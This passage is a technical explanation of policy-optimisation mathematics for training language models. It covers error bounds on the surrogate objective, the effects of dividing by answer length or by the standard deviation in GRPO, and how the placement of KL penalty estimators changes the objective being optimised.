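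The other addition was to treat the inference engine's probabilities as the rollout policy $\mu$. Rounding differences between the inference and training programs then affect the approximation in the same way as stale weights, and the ratio that corrects for them is a required part of the surrogate. The same account can be used to check any proposed change to the loss. The gradient should still match $\nabla_\theta J$, up to a constant factor, when the two policies are the same. Dividing each answer's loss by its length fails this check, and Zheng and colleagues tested that change, among others, in training runs.

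## Mathematical bounds on the approximation error

The remainder $\Delta$ gives the surrogate's error exactly, but estimating it requires the same products of ratios that make the whole-answer correction so noisy. Researchers have therefore looked for a quantity $B$ that is certain to be at least as large as $|\Delta|$ and depends only on how far apart the two policies are. With such a bound,

$$J(\pi)-J(\mu)\ge L'_\mu(\pi)-B$$

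so the expected reward must rise if the surrogate gain $L'_\mu(\pi)$ exceeds $B$. A surrogate gain of 0.10 and a bound of 0.04, for example, guarantee a true gain of at least 0.06. If the surrogate gain is below $B$, the reward may rise or fall. A bound is vacuous if no possible surrogate gain could exceed it, because it is then true but can never guarantee an improvement.

### The classical bound

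The usual measure of policy change in these bounds is total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in probability:

$$D_{\mathrm{TV}}(s_t)=\tfrac12\sum_v\big|\pi(v\mid s_t)-\mu(v\mid s_t)\big|$$

The total variation is the amount of probability that has moved from some tokens to others. It is 0.1 in the two-token example, where the probability of "a" rises from 0.5 to 0.6. We write $D_{\max}$ for the largest total variation across all contexts (a context is a prompt plus the tokens written so far), and we assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1.

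The true gain and the surrogate gain are both averages of $g_t(s_t)$, the expected advantage of the new policy's next token in context $s_t$. The true gain averages over contexts from the new policy, and the surrogate gain averages over contexts from the old one. The error at position $t$ therefore depends on how large $g_t$ can be and how much the distribution of contexts has shifted.

The old policy's advantages average to zero over its own choices, so $g_t$ comes entirely from the probability that has moved:

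$$|g_t(s_t)|=\Big|\sum_v\big(\pi(v\mid s_t)-\mu(v\mid s_t)\big)A^\mu(s_t,v)\Big|\le 2D_{\max}$$

At the first position both policies have the same context, the prompt. Each later token adds at most $D_{\max}$ to the total variation between the two distributions of contexts, which is therefore at most $(t-1)D_{\max}$ at position $t$. The two averages of $g_t$ can differ by at most twice its maximum size times this shift, or $4(t-1)D_{\max}^2$. Adding up the positions gives

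$$|\Delta|\le\sum_{t=1}^{T}4(t-1)D_{\max}^2=2T(T-1)D_{\max}^2$$

The bound depends on the square of the answer's length because there are $T$ positions and the possible shift in contexts also grows with position. Doubling the length roughly quadruples the bound.

In the two-token example, the bound is $2\times2\times1\times0.1^2=0.04$. The surrogate gain is 0.10, so the true gain must be at least 0.06, and it is 0.11.

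The bound is much less useful for long answers, and Li and colleagues call the classical bounds vacuous for long tasks. In their example, answers have 4,096 tokens and the largest per-token KL divergence is 0.0001. By Pinsker's inequality, $D_{\mathrm{TV}}\le\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}/2}$, $D_{\max}$ is at most 0.0071. The resulting bound is 1,677, although the reward cannot change by more than 1.

The original bounds were already too strict for practical use. In the TRPO paper, Schulman and colleagues proved a discounted version, in which $1/(1-\gamma)$ replaces $T$, and noted that the penalty it implies would make the steps "very small". They replaced the penalty with a limit on the KL divergence. Enforcing this limit in every state was impractical, so they limited the average over visited states instead and called this a heuristic. The practical algorithm therefore does not have the theorem's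 guarantee.

These bounds all concern the size of the gain. For the gradient, Li and Liu (2025) give a bias that grows quadratically with $T$ and linearly with the maximum divergence.

### Bounds that grow more slowly with length

The classical argument uses an estimate of the shift in contexts that grows without limit, although total variation can never exceed 1. Capping the estimate at 1 reduces the error bound in the 4,096-token example from 1,677 to 114.

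Li and colleagues derive two slower-growing bounds by measuring the shift with KL divergence. The KL divergence between the two distributions of contexts is the sum of the expected per-token divergences, so it is at most $(t-1)K_{\max}$, where $K_{\max}$ is the largest per-token KL divergence. Pinsker's inequality takes a square root, so the total variation between contexts grows only as $\sqrt{t-1}$. This gives the Pinsker-marginal bound:

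$$|\Delta|\le 2K_{\max}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sqrt{t-1}\le\tfrac43\,T^{3/2}K_{\max}$$

The mixed bound uses the divergence between the two distributions of complete answers. Contexts are parts of answers, so they cannot have shifted more than the answers have. With $K_{\text{ans}}$ and $D_{\text{ans}}$ for the KL divergence and total variation between complete answers, the two versions are

$$|\Delta|\le 2T\sqrt{K_{\max}K_{\text{ans}}}\qquad\text{and}\qquad|\Delta|\le 4T\,D_{\max}D_{\text{ans}}$$

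The example also assumes that $D_{\max}$ is 0.005, $K_{\text{ans}}$ is 0.01 and $D_{\text{ans}}$ is 0.05.

| Bound | Growth with length | Value at 4,096 tokens |
|---|---|---:|
| Classical | $T^2$ | 1,677 |
| Pinsker-marginal, KL version | $T^{1.5}$ | 35 |
| Mixed, KL version | $T$ | 8.2 |
| Mixed, total-variation version | $T$ | 4.1 |

The bound falls from 1,677 to 4.1, a factor of 409, but part of the drop comes from using different inputs. The classical bound uses 0.0071, from Pinsker's inequality, while the last row uses 0.005. With 0.005 in both, the classical bound is 839 and the improvement is about 205-fold.

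The mixed bound grows in proportion to $T$ only if the divergence between complete answers stays fixed as answers get longer. If every token adds the same KL divergence, $K_{\text{ans}}$ is $TK_{\max}$, and the KL version of the mixed bound becomes $2T^{3/2}K_{\max}$, which is larger than the Pinsker-marginal bound. This does not happen in the example because most tokens are assumed to change very little, with an average per-token KL divergence about 41 times smaller than the maximum.

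The adaptive bound takes account of such differences between positions. It starts from the exact remainder and combines the average change at each token with the largest possible change in the continuation:

$$|\Delta|\le4\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bar D_t\,\min\Big(1,\;(T-t)D_{\max},\;\sqrt{(T-t)K_{\max}/2}\Big)$$

$\bar D_t$ is the average total variation at position $t$ over contexts from the old policy. Positions where the policies agree add almost nothing to the bound. The worst-case quantities $D_{\max}$ and $K_{\max}$ still appear, but only for the continuation.

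For agents, *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reduces the length by counting turns instead of tokens. It uses the product of a turn's token ratios as the turn's importance ratio. If each turn's KL divergence is at most $K$ and there are $N$ turns, the penalty is $N(N-1)K$. A loss with separate token ratios adds $N(L-1)K$, where $L$ is the maximum number of tokens in a turn. For eight turns of up to 500 tokens, the penalty is $56K$ and the added term is $3{,}992K$. Counting turns therefore helps mainly when the loss also uses the product of ratios, which is noisier.

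### Whether a bound of 4.1 is non-vacuous

A longer version of the paper by Li and colleagues claims the "first non-vacuous monotonic improvement guarantees" for long tasks, but the conference abstract says only that the method "reduces the vacuity of traditional bounds". The numerical example supports the weaker claim, because its best bound, 4.1, is still more than four times the maximum reward.

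If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the expected reward cannot change by more than the total variation between complete answers, which is 0.05 in this example. The bound on the surrogate's error in approximating the expected reward is 82 times as large as this maximum change.

The surrogate gain, which is the average of the reward times $\sum_t(r_t-1)$, cannot get near 4.1 either. For ratios close to 1, a KL divergence of 0.01 between complete answers gives this sum a standard deviation of about 0.14. With rewards between 0 and 1, the surrogate gain can be at most half of that, about 0.07, so none of the bounds in the table could guarantee an improvement in this example.

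The bounds can guarantee an improvement when the policy change is small enough, because they shrink faster than the surrogate gain. If every token has the same small KL divergence, then by the same calculation the Pinsker-marginal bound is below the largest possible surrogate gain when the per-token divergence is less than about $0.28/T^2$. At 4,096 tokens this threshold is $1.7\times10^{-8}$, about 6,000 times smaller than the example's maximum, and the surrogate gain is then at most 0.006. The classical bound also becomes non-vacuous, but only for even smaller steps.

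### The two bounds of Qi and colleagues

Qi and colleagues bound the exact remainder in two ways. With $\xi$ for the largest absolute reward, their results are

$$J(\pi)-J(\mu)\ge L'_\mu(\pi)-2\xi\,T(T-1)\,D_{\max}^2$$

$$J(\pi)-J(\mu)\ge L'_\mu(\pi)-4\xi\,D_{\text{sum}},\qquad D_{\text{sum}}=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}D_{\mathrm{TV}}(s_t)\Big]$$

The first bound is the classical one for answers of finite length without discounting. The second, the average-divergence bound, averages over answers from the old policy but sums the divergence over tokens, so $D_{\text{sum}}$ usually grows with answer length.

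Both proofs multiply the change at one token by the change in its continuation. The average of $|r_t-1|$ over the old policy's tokens is $2D_{\mathrm{TV}}(s_t)$, and the corresponding average for the continuation is twice the total variation between the two policies' continuations. Qi and colleagues bound that total variation by $(T-t)D_{\max}$ in the first proof and by 1, its largest possible value, in the second. Using 1 removes the square of the length, but it also discards a factor that shrinks as the policies get closer.

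As a result, the average-divergence bound can never guarantee an improvement. The same formula for the average of $|r_t-1|$ limits the surrogate gain:

$$L'_\mu(\pi)\le\xi\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\Big[\sum_t|r_t-1|\Big]=2\xi D_{\text{sum}}$$

The penalty, $4\xi D_{\text{sum}}$, is twice the largest possible surrogate gain, so the right-hand side of the bound is at most $-2\xi D_{\text{sum}}$, however small the policy change is. In the two-token example, $D_{\text{sum}}$ is 0.2, the penalty is 0.8, and the surrogate gain is 0.10.

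The bound still limits how far the reward can fall, but a simpler argument gives a limit that is at least as tight. Qi and colleagues prove that the total variation between complete answers is at most $D_{\text{sum}}$, so the reward cannot fall by more than $2\xi D_{\text{sum}}$, whatever the value of the surrogate.

Qi and colleagues recommend the average form for long answers because it avoids the $T^2$ penalty, and *Stale but Stable* (2026) uses it in the main text for the same reason. The smaller penalty is an advantage when comparing the two bounds, but the average-divergence bound still cannot guarantee that a step is an improvement. *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (2026) states that a trust region can provide such a guarantee, and then limits $D_{\text{sum}}$.

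The maximum-divergence bound can guarantee improvement, but only for very small changes. Since $D_{\text{sum}}$ is at most $TD_{\max}$, the surrogate gain is at most $2\xi TD_{\max}$. For this to exceed the penalty,

$$2\xi TD_{\max}>2\xi T(T-1)D_{\max}^2\quad\Longrightarrow\quad D_{\max}<\frac{1}{T-1}$$

The limit is about 0.00024 for 4,096 tokens and about 0.00003 for 32,768 tokens. Meeting the limit is necessary but not sufficient, because the surrogate gain is usually far below its maximum.

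*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) gives an older average-divergence bound that avoids the defect of the new one. It multiplies the average total variation by the largest expected advantage in any state. Both factors shrink as the policies converge, so the penalty eventually falls below the surrogate gain. However, the bound introduces another maximum over all states, and Achiam and colleagues still expected the guaranteed update to take "too-small steps in practice".

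### Why a small average does not control the maximum

A change at one token can greatly increase the maximum total variation across an answer's tokens while barely affecting the average. In a mixture-of-experts model, for instance, a switch of experts can move a token's probability from 0.9 to 0.001, so the total variation at that token is about 0.9. If the distributions at the answer's other 4,095 tokens do not change, the average is only about 0.0002.

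Contexts that the old policy rarely reaches also have little weight in the average, but they can matter when the new policy reaches them more often. Suppose the old policy starts 1 per cent of its answers with an unusual method and almost always succeeds with it, while all its other answers fail. The new policy uses the method in 3 per cent of answers but almost always fails with it. The total variation between the two policies is 0.02 at the opening token. The change in later tokens adds about 0.01 when weighted by how often the old policy uses the method, so $D_{\text{sum}}$ is about 0.03.

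The surrogate estimates a gain of about 0.01 in this case. The opening has a ratio of 3 and the later token a ratio near 0, so the sum of $r_t-1$ is about $2-1=1$ in the 1 per cent of answers that earn a reward. But the true expected reward falls from about 0.01 to almost zero. If the method is ten times rarer under both policies, the estimated gain, the true loss and $D_{\text{sum}}$ are all ten times smaller, but their signs stay the same. Therefore no limit on $D_{\text{sum}}$ alone, however strict, can guarantee that the reward rises when the surrogate does.

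PPO clipping does not control the maximum divergence either. Qi and colleagues give the example of a token whose probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80. Its ratio is 0.808, just above a lower clipping limit of 0.8, but the total variation is at least 0.19. For a 4,096-token answer, 0.19 is nearly 800 times the largest value at which the maximum-divergence bound could guarantee an improvement.

Li and colleagues propose a mask that drops every answer containing a token above a KL limit. The mask checks only the contexts in the sampled answers, whereas their error bound requires the limit to hold in every context the policies could reach. If the mask removes any answer, the limit has been exceeded and the bound does not apply. A high acceptance rate is evidence that the limit holds everywhere but cannot prove it.

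The longer version of the paper also gives a guarantee without this condition. It takes the masked surrogate gain and subtracts the rejection rate, the total variation between complete answers, and a bound on the error for accepted answers. This guarantee can never certify an improvement because, with rewards between 0 and 1, the gain from accepted answers is at most the total variation being subtracted.

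### Training runs outside the guaranteed region

Successful runs use limits far above those the bounds require. Qi and colleagues trained stably with per-token total-variation thresholds of 0.15 to 0.2, in some runs with answers of up to 16,384 tokens. At that length, the maximum-divergence bound can guarantee an improvement only if $D_{\max}$ is below 0.00006. At $D_{\max} = 0.2$, the penalty would be about 21 million, for a reward of at most 1. The penalty may be even larger, because the thresholds block updates that would move a token's probability further from the old policy's but do not strictly cap the policy change.

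A tighter bound can still suggest a better training rule. Mao and colleagues based their stricter limits for early tokens on a bound in which the penalty for a change at position $t$ is proportional to $T-t$, and they also limited the average divergence of each prefix. With their settings for a 1.7-billion-parameter model and answers of 8,000 tokens, this reduces the worst-case penalty from about 2.9 million to 360,000. Both figures are too large to be useful for a reward between 0 and 1, but the model's best score on problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, was 31.9 per cent, compared with 28.2 per cent under a uniform threshold. Randomly reassigning the position-dependent thresholds to other tokens gave worse results. The bound therefore helped identify which tokens to restrict most, although it was far too loose to set the size of the limit.

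Worst-case bounds can be very loose. In the earlier example of 10,000-token answers, with independent ratios typically 0.001 above or below 1, the pair terms usually add up to about 0.01 or less, but the classical bound is 50. The Pinsker-marginal bound accounts for some of the cancellation between ratios and gives 0.67, which is still well above the largest possible surrogate gain of about 0.05.

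The guarantee is also stricter than successful training requires. It applies to each update separately, but a run can improve overall even if some updates lower the expected reward. The expected reward can also be higher than the approximation predicts, as in the two-token example. A run can therefore succeed even if the error was large at some steps, and an update that fails to meet a bound may still have a small error.

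A developer could measure the error of one update by comparing the surrogate gain with the change in reward on fresh answers from the policies before and after the update, but this takes many samples. With 4,096 independent answers from each policy, each graded right or wrong, and a success rate near one half, the standard error of the measured change is about 0.011, which may be larger than the gain from a single update.

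## Changes to the loss that change which reward is optimised

Most training code modifies the plain surrogate by dividing the loss by answer length, dividing the advantage by a standard deviation, or adding a penalty for moving away from a reference model. On-policy, the plain surrogate has exactly the gradient of the expected reward $J$, so any departure from that gradient comes from these modifications.

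A change to the loss is harmless if the average update is still a positive multiple of $\nabla_\theta J$, because the learning rate can compensate for the factor. If the direction changes, the update may still be the gradient of another objective, which a developer can write down and judge. Some changes produce an update that is not the gradient of any function.

### Subtracting the group mean

Including an answer's own reward in the group mean shortens the step but keeps its direction, whatever the group size $G$:

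$$R_i-\frac1G\sum_{j=1}^{G}R_j=\frac{G-1}{G}\Big(R_i-\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\ne i}R_j\Big)$$

The bracket is the leave-one-out advantage, so the expected update is $(1-1/G)\nabla_\theta J$, as *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows. The factor $1-1/G$ would matter only if group sizes varied. A prompt with 4 answers would then have a factor of 0.75, and one with 16 answers a factor of 0.94. In MiniRL, their baseline algorithm, Zheng and colleagues subtract the group mean from each reward but do not divide by length or standard deviation.

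### Dividing by answer length

GRPO averages the loss over each answer's tokens, which replaces the advantage $A$ with $A/|y|$. Without a baseline, this has a clear meaning. The length of a given answer does not depend on the weights, so

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\frac{R}{|y|}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\Big]=\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\frac{R}{|y|}\Big]$$

The objective is reward per token. A model that uses 100 tokens per response and solves 10 per cent of its problems therefore scores the same as one that uses 1,000 tokens per response and solves all of them.

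A baseline's contribution to the plain surrogate's gradient averages to zero. When the loss is divided by the answer length $|y|$, a baseline $b$ adds the term $-b\,\nabla_\theta\mathbb{E}[1/|y|]$, which is generally not zero. Suppose a model writes 100-token answers with probability $q$ and 1,000-token answers otherwise, and is right half the time at either length. Changing $q$ doesn't change the expected reward. The average of $1/|y|$ is $0.001+0.009q$, so the slope of the length-divided update with respect to $q$ is $0.0045-0.009b$. The model therefore learns to write shorter answers with a baseline of 0 and longer ones with a baseline of 1. The slope is zero only when the baseline is 0.5.

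GRPO's baseline is the mean reward, which happens to be 0.5 here, but that does not fix the problem in general. Suppose the model writes four kinds of answer equally often:

| Answer | Advantage | Advantage divided by length |
|---|---:|---:|
| Right, 100 tokens | +0.5 | +0.005 |
| Right, 1,000 tokens | +0.5 | +0.0005 |
| Wrong, 100 tokens | −0.5 | −0.005 |
| Wrong, 1,000 tokens | −0.5 | −0.0005 |

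Making a wrong answer longer does not increase its reward, but the update favours it because dividing by length reduces the penalty per token from 0.005 to 0.0005. Among correct answers, the update favours shorter ones. Liu, Chen and colleagues identified this pattern and found that wrong answers were shorter after they removed the division.

The update can also work against an improvement. Suppose a small change in the weights makes the model reason more fully, so that 1 per cent of its answers go from short and right to long and right, and another 1 per cent go from long and wrong to long and right. The success rate rises by one percentage point. The slope along this change is $+0.01$ with the plain advantages but $-0.000035$ with the length-divided ones, so training on the length-divided advantages moves the weights the other way.

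With the mean reward as baseline, this update is not the gradient of any objective. If it were, the changes in that objective around any closed loop of policies would sum to zero. Suppose a model has the same success rate at every length. Its success rate rises from 0.4 to 0.6 while all answers have 100 tokens, the answers lengthen to 1,000 tokens, the success rate falls back to 0.4, and the answers shorten to 100 tokens again. The first step adds $0.2/100=0.002$ and the third subtracts $0.2/1{,}000=0.0002$. The changes in length add nothing, because the success rate doesn't depend on length. The policy therefore returns to its starting point with a net gain of 0.0018.

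Liu, Chen and colleagues found this division in all five open-source PPO implementations they checked, including some that predate GRPO, although the PPO formula does not contain it. They suspect that it came from pretraining code, which packs text into fixed-length blocks, so an average over tokens divides by a constant.

### Dividing by a constant or by the token total

Dr. GRPO, the remedy proposed by Liu, Chen and colleagues, divides by a constant such as the maximum answer length. This only rescales the reward term, but a developer who also has a penalty in the loss must scale the penalty by the same constant to keep the two in balance.

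Another option is to divide the summed loss by the total number of tokens in the batch. In a large batch, this total is close to the number of answers times their mean length, so the update is close to $\nabla_\theta J$ divided by the mean length. The steps shrink as answers get longer but keep their direction. With 4,096 answers averaging 550 tokens, replacing a 100-token answer with a 1,000-token one changes the divisor by only 0.04 per cent.

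The formulas in *Balanced Aggregation* (2026) and *Learning When to Think* (2026) instead divide by the total number of tokens in one prompt's group of answers. For 16 answers with the same average length, that replacement changes the divisor by 10 per cent, so a weaker form of the length bias remains. Dividing by the group's total also gives less weight to prompts with longer answers, which are usually the harder problems. A prompt whose answers average 1,000 tokens has a tenth of the weight of one whose answers average 100.

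Developers disagree about which average is biased. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's guide, warns that averaging over all tokens lets long answers dominate the loss. *EviRover* (2026) adds that GRPO's advantages sum to zero over a group, but no longer do so once each is multiplied by its answer's length. This is true but does not bias the gradient of $J$. The gradient of the whole answer's log-probability, before it is multiplied by the advantage, has to average to zero. That gradient is a sum over tokens, so a long answer should contribute more terms.

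*EviRover* makes a stronger argument about noise. When a few answers are very long, they contribute most of the update. In a group with eight answers of 100 tokens and eight of 1,000, weighting by length reduces the effective number of answers from 16 to about 9.6. Averaging within each answer first avoids this but changes the direction of the update.

The projects that divided by token totals or constants did so to let long answers keep their full influence. *Learning When to Think* trains a model to choose between brief and long reasoning, and per-answer averaging would have weakened the gradients for the long mode, which handles the hardest problems. *Falcon Perception-HD* (2026) trains a model to list the objects in crowded images. Early in training, short outputs were more likely to have positive advantages, and dividing by length gave their tokens about ten times the weight, which pushed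 the model towards listing fewer objects.

### Dividing by the standard deviation

GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. With rewards of 0 or 1, let $p$ be the probability that the model answers a given prompt correctly. The expected reward is $p$ and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. If the software knew both exactly, the average update for that prompt would be

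$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{R-p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\Big]=\frac{\nabla_\theta\,p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}$$

By the chain rule, this is the gradient of a function of $p$ whose slope is $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. That function is $2\arcsin\sqrt p$, so without the length division the objective over all prompts is

$$J^{\text{std}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal D}\big[2\arcsin\sqrt{p_\theta(x)}\,\big]$$

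Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, derived this result, and also worked out the exact objective for groups of finite size. The slope of the objective is the weight that a prompt receives. The last column below applies their finite-group formula to groups of 16:

| Success rate $p$ | Weight with exact mean and deviation | Weight with groups of 16 |
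|---|---:|---:|
| 0.01 or 0.99 | 10.1 | 3.7 |
| 0.1 or 0.9 | 3.3 | 2.8 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.9 |

In theory, a prompt that the model solves 1 per cent of the time counts five times as much as one it solves half the time. With groups of 16, it counts only about twice as much, because the advantage of a single correct answer in the group cannot exceed $\sqrt{15}\approx3.9$. Many implementations add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, and Davis and Recht show that a larger constant brings the objective closer to plain $p$.

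For a single prompt, raising $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ always raises $p$, but across prompts the sum of these terms can rise while the average success rate falls. For example, if an update raises the success rate on one prompt from 0.01 to 0.03 and lowers it on another from 0.50 to 0.47, the average falls from 0.255 to 0.25, but the sum of the two arcsine terms rises by about 0.09.

Liu, Chen and colleagues call this a difficulty bias and remove the division by the standard deviation. They point out that reinforcement learning usually normalises advantages over a whole batch, which only rescales the update because every prompt gets the same factor. Davis and Recht place GRPO in a family of methods that each maximise an increasing function of $p$. Plain REINFORCE maximises $p$ itself, training only on right answers maximises roughly $\log p$, and dividing by the variance instead of the standard deviation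 maximises roughly the log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. They write that they "do not see a reason to prefer any" of these to $p$, though they expect the best choice to depend on the task. A model flexible enough to answer every prompt correctly would maximise all these functions.

According to Davis and Recht, algorithm designers usually justify such weights as a way to reduce variance. Favouring hard problems would be a weak reason for this particular weight, since it favours nearly solved problems just as much. The $\log p$ objective, which has a weight of $1/p$, does favour hard problems. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) proves that GRPO training with 0/1 rewards and a reference model still settles at a higher success rate than the reference model's.

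The arcsine result requires 0/1 rewards. With graded rewards, the update for a prompt still points towards a higher expected reward, but the standard deviation depends on more than the mean, so the weighting is generally not a function of the expected reward.

### The two halves of a KL gradient

The remaining common addition is the KL penalty. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning, and the purpose is to prevent the policy from losing earlier abilities or exploiting errors in a learned reward. The intended objective is

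$$J(\theta)-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big],\qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big]$$

The policy appears twice in the divergence, once as the source of the answers and once inside the logarithm. If $k(y)$ is any estimate of the divergence computed from one answer, the gradient of its average therefore has two parts:

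$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[k]=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta k\big]}_{\text{the estimate changes}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[k\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]}_{\text{the answers change}}$$

A developer can subtract $\beta k$ from the reward, where the software treats it as a plain number and so keeps only the second part. Alternatively, the developer can add $\beta k$ to the loss, an approach GRPO made popular. The software then differentiates $k$ with the answers held fixed, which keeps only the first part. Tang and Munos (2025) identified this omission in several open-source projects in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*.

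The most obvious estimate is the log-ratio itself. Its gradient is $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, which averages to zero, so only the second part of the gradient remains. The log-ratio therefore gives exactly the intended penalty when it is in the reward, but when it is in the loss it only adds noise to the gradient and gives no penalty.

### What each estimator optimises

Three estimates are in common use. With $\rho=\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_\theta$ for one token, they are

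$$k_1=-\log\rho,\qquad k_2=\tfrac12(\log\rho)^2,\qquad k_3=\rho-1-\log\rho$$

GRPO puts $k_3$ in the loss. *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) traces this choice to the argument that $k_3$ is an unbiased, low-variance estimator of the KL divergence. But an unbiased estimator of the divergence can still have the wrong gradient, as $k_1$ does.

Suppose an answer is a single token, "a" or "b". The reference model chooses "a" with probability 0.5, and the policy now chooses it with probability 0.9. A positive slope means the penalty pulls the policy back towards the reference.

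| Penalty | Divergence it lowers, for one token | Slope in the example |
|---|---|---:|
| $k_1$ in the reward | $D_{\mathrm{KL}}[\pi_\theta\Vert\pi_{\text{ref}}]$, as intended | 2.20 |
| $k_1$ in the loss | none | 0 |
| $k_2$ in the loss | $D_{\mathrm{KL}}[\pi_\theta\Vert\pi_{\text{ref}}]$, as intended | 2.20 |
| $k_3$ in the loss | $D_{\mathrm{KL}}[\pi_{\text{ref}}\Vert\pi_\theta]$ | 4.44 |
| $k_3$ in the reward | $D_{\mathrm{KL}}[\pi_\theta\Vert\pi_{\text{ref}}]-D_{\mathrm{KL}}[\pi_{\text{ref}}\Vert\pi_\theta]$ | −2.25 |

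Putting $k_3$ in the loss swaps the two policies in the divergence, which gives a legitimate but different penalty. Liu, Liu and colleagues compare the factors that multiply the token's gradient, which are $-\log\rho$ for the intended penalty and $1-\rho$ for $k_3$. The two are nearly equal when $\rho$ is close to 1. For a token with probability 0.5 under the policy and 0.001 under the reference, the intended factor is 6.2 and the $k_3$ factor is 1.0. With the probabilities reversed, the factors are $-6.2$ and $-499$. The $k_3$ penalty is therefore weaker than intended when the policy makes a token much more likely than the reference does, and far stronger when the policy makes it much less likely.

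The swap also changes which policy is best. Suppose there are only two possible answers, right and wrong, and the reference model is right 10 per cent of the time. With $\beta=0.5$, Tang and Munos's formulas for the best policy imply a success rate of 45 per cent under the intended penalty and 59 per cent under the swapped one. With $\beta=0.05$, the intended penalty gives the higher rate, almost exactly 100 per cent compared with about 96 per cent, because the swapped penalty becomes very large if the policy stops giving an answer that the reference model gives.

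The penalty in the last row of the table can push the policy away from the reference. Its second term rewards the policy for dropping tokens that the reference uses, and this reward has no upper limit.

### Answers of many tokens

For longer answers, a penalty in the loss usually adds up one estimate per token, and this omits something further. Write $\ell_t$ for the log-ratio $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ at token $t$. The full gradient of the divergence is

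$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_t\Big(\ell_t+\sum_{s>t}\ell_s\Big)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)\Big]$$

With $k_2$ in the loss, only $\ell_t$ remains in the bracket, so the penalty leaves out a token's effect on later tokens. If an opening phrase leads into text where the policy and the reference differ greatly, the full gradient makes the opening less likely, while the per-token loss only adjusts the text after it.

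Liu, Liu and colleagues prove that $k_2$ in the loss has the same gradient as $k_1$ in the reward. This seems to contradict the point above, but their proof treats the whole answer as one action, so it squares the log-ratio of the complete answer. The equivalence fails when the squared token log-ratios are summed instead, because that sum leaves out the products between different tokens.

Tang and Munos show that with $k_3$ in the loss, the gradient of the per-token sum does not match even part of the gradient of any whole-answer divergence. Minimising the sum lowers $D_{\mathrm{KL}}[\pi_{\text{ref}}\Vert\pi_\theta]$ at each position in contexts that the policy generates, but does not account for how training changes those contexts. GRPO's standard penalty, which is $k_3$ in the loss, therefore has a clear meaning at each token but no clear objective for the whole answer. Only $k_1$ in the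 reward keeps its exact meaning for answers of any length.

### Evidence on KL placement

In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on maths problems with four of these penalties. With $k_3$ in the reward, training partially or completely collapsed at every value of $\beta$ from 0.05 to 1. They attribute the collapse to high bias and variance, and the negative slope in the example above suggests how the bias could cause it. Putting $k_1$ in the loss made several runs unstable. In a smaller experiment by Liu, Liu and colleagues, it made almost no difference compared with using no penalty. Both results are consistent with a term that adds only noise.

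The other two penalties trained stably. $k_1$ in the reward, which gives the exact gradient, fairly consistently produced better models than $k_3$ in the loss, but the size of the gain in each subject depended on the model. At $\beta=0.05$, the average relative gain for Qwen was 6 per cent on maths tests and 19 per cent on college science questions outside the training subject. For Llama, it was 16 per cent on maths and 4 per cent on science.

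The choice between $k_3$ in the loss and the correct gradient matters less when the policy stays near the reference. Tang and Munos found that the two gave a similar trade-off between reward and divergence when they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on maths. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one, starting from a large divergence. The per-token $k_3$ loss made little progress, the per-token version of the correct gradient did better, and the whole-answer gradient did best.

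None of the four penalties that Shah and colleagues studied has an exact gradient off-policy. A penalty in the reward is at least subject to the PPO loss's importance ratio and clipping, but Liu, Liu and colleagues report that implementations with the penalty in the loss commonly omit the ratio. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses the weights that each form of the penalty needs off-policy. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) combines the value of $k_3$ with the gradient of $k_2$, but notes that this gradient also becomes biased off-policy. Inexact penalties can still be useful, since both $k_1$ in the reward and $k_3$ in the loss stabilised asynchronous runs by Shah and colleagues that were unstable with no penalty.

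Some developers drop the penalty. Liu, Chen and colleagues argue that its purpose is to keep the policy's outputs within the range where a learned reward model is accurate, so it is unnecessary when a program checks the answers. They add that removing it saves the memory and computation that the reference model needs.

### Clipping the KL penalty

The log-ratio of a whole answer can be extreme, so some implementations clip it to the range from $-\tau$ to $\tau$ before multiplying by $\beta$. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, bound the effect. With $\ell$ for the log-ratio of the complete answer, clipping changes the value of the objective by at most

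$$\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\max(|\ell|-\tau,\,0)\big]$$

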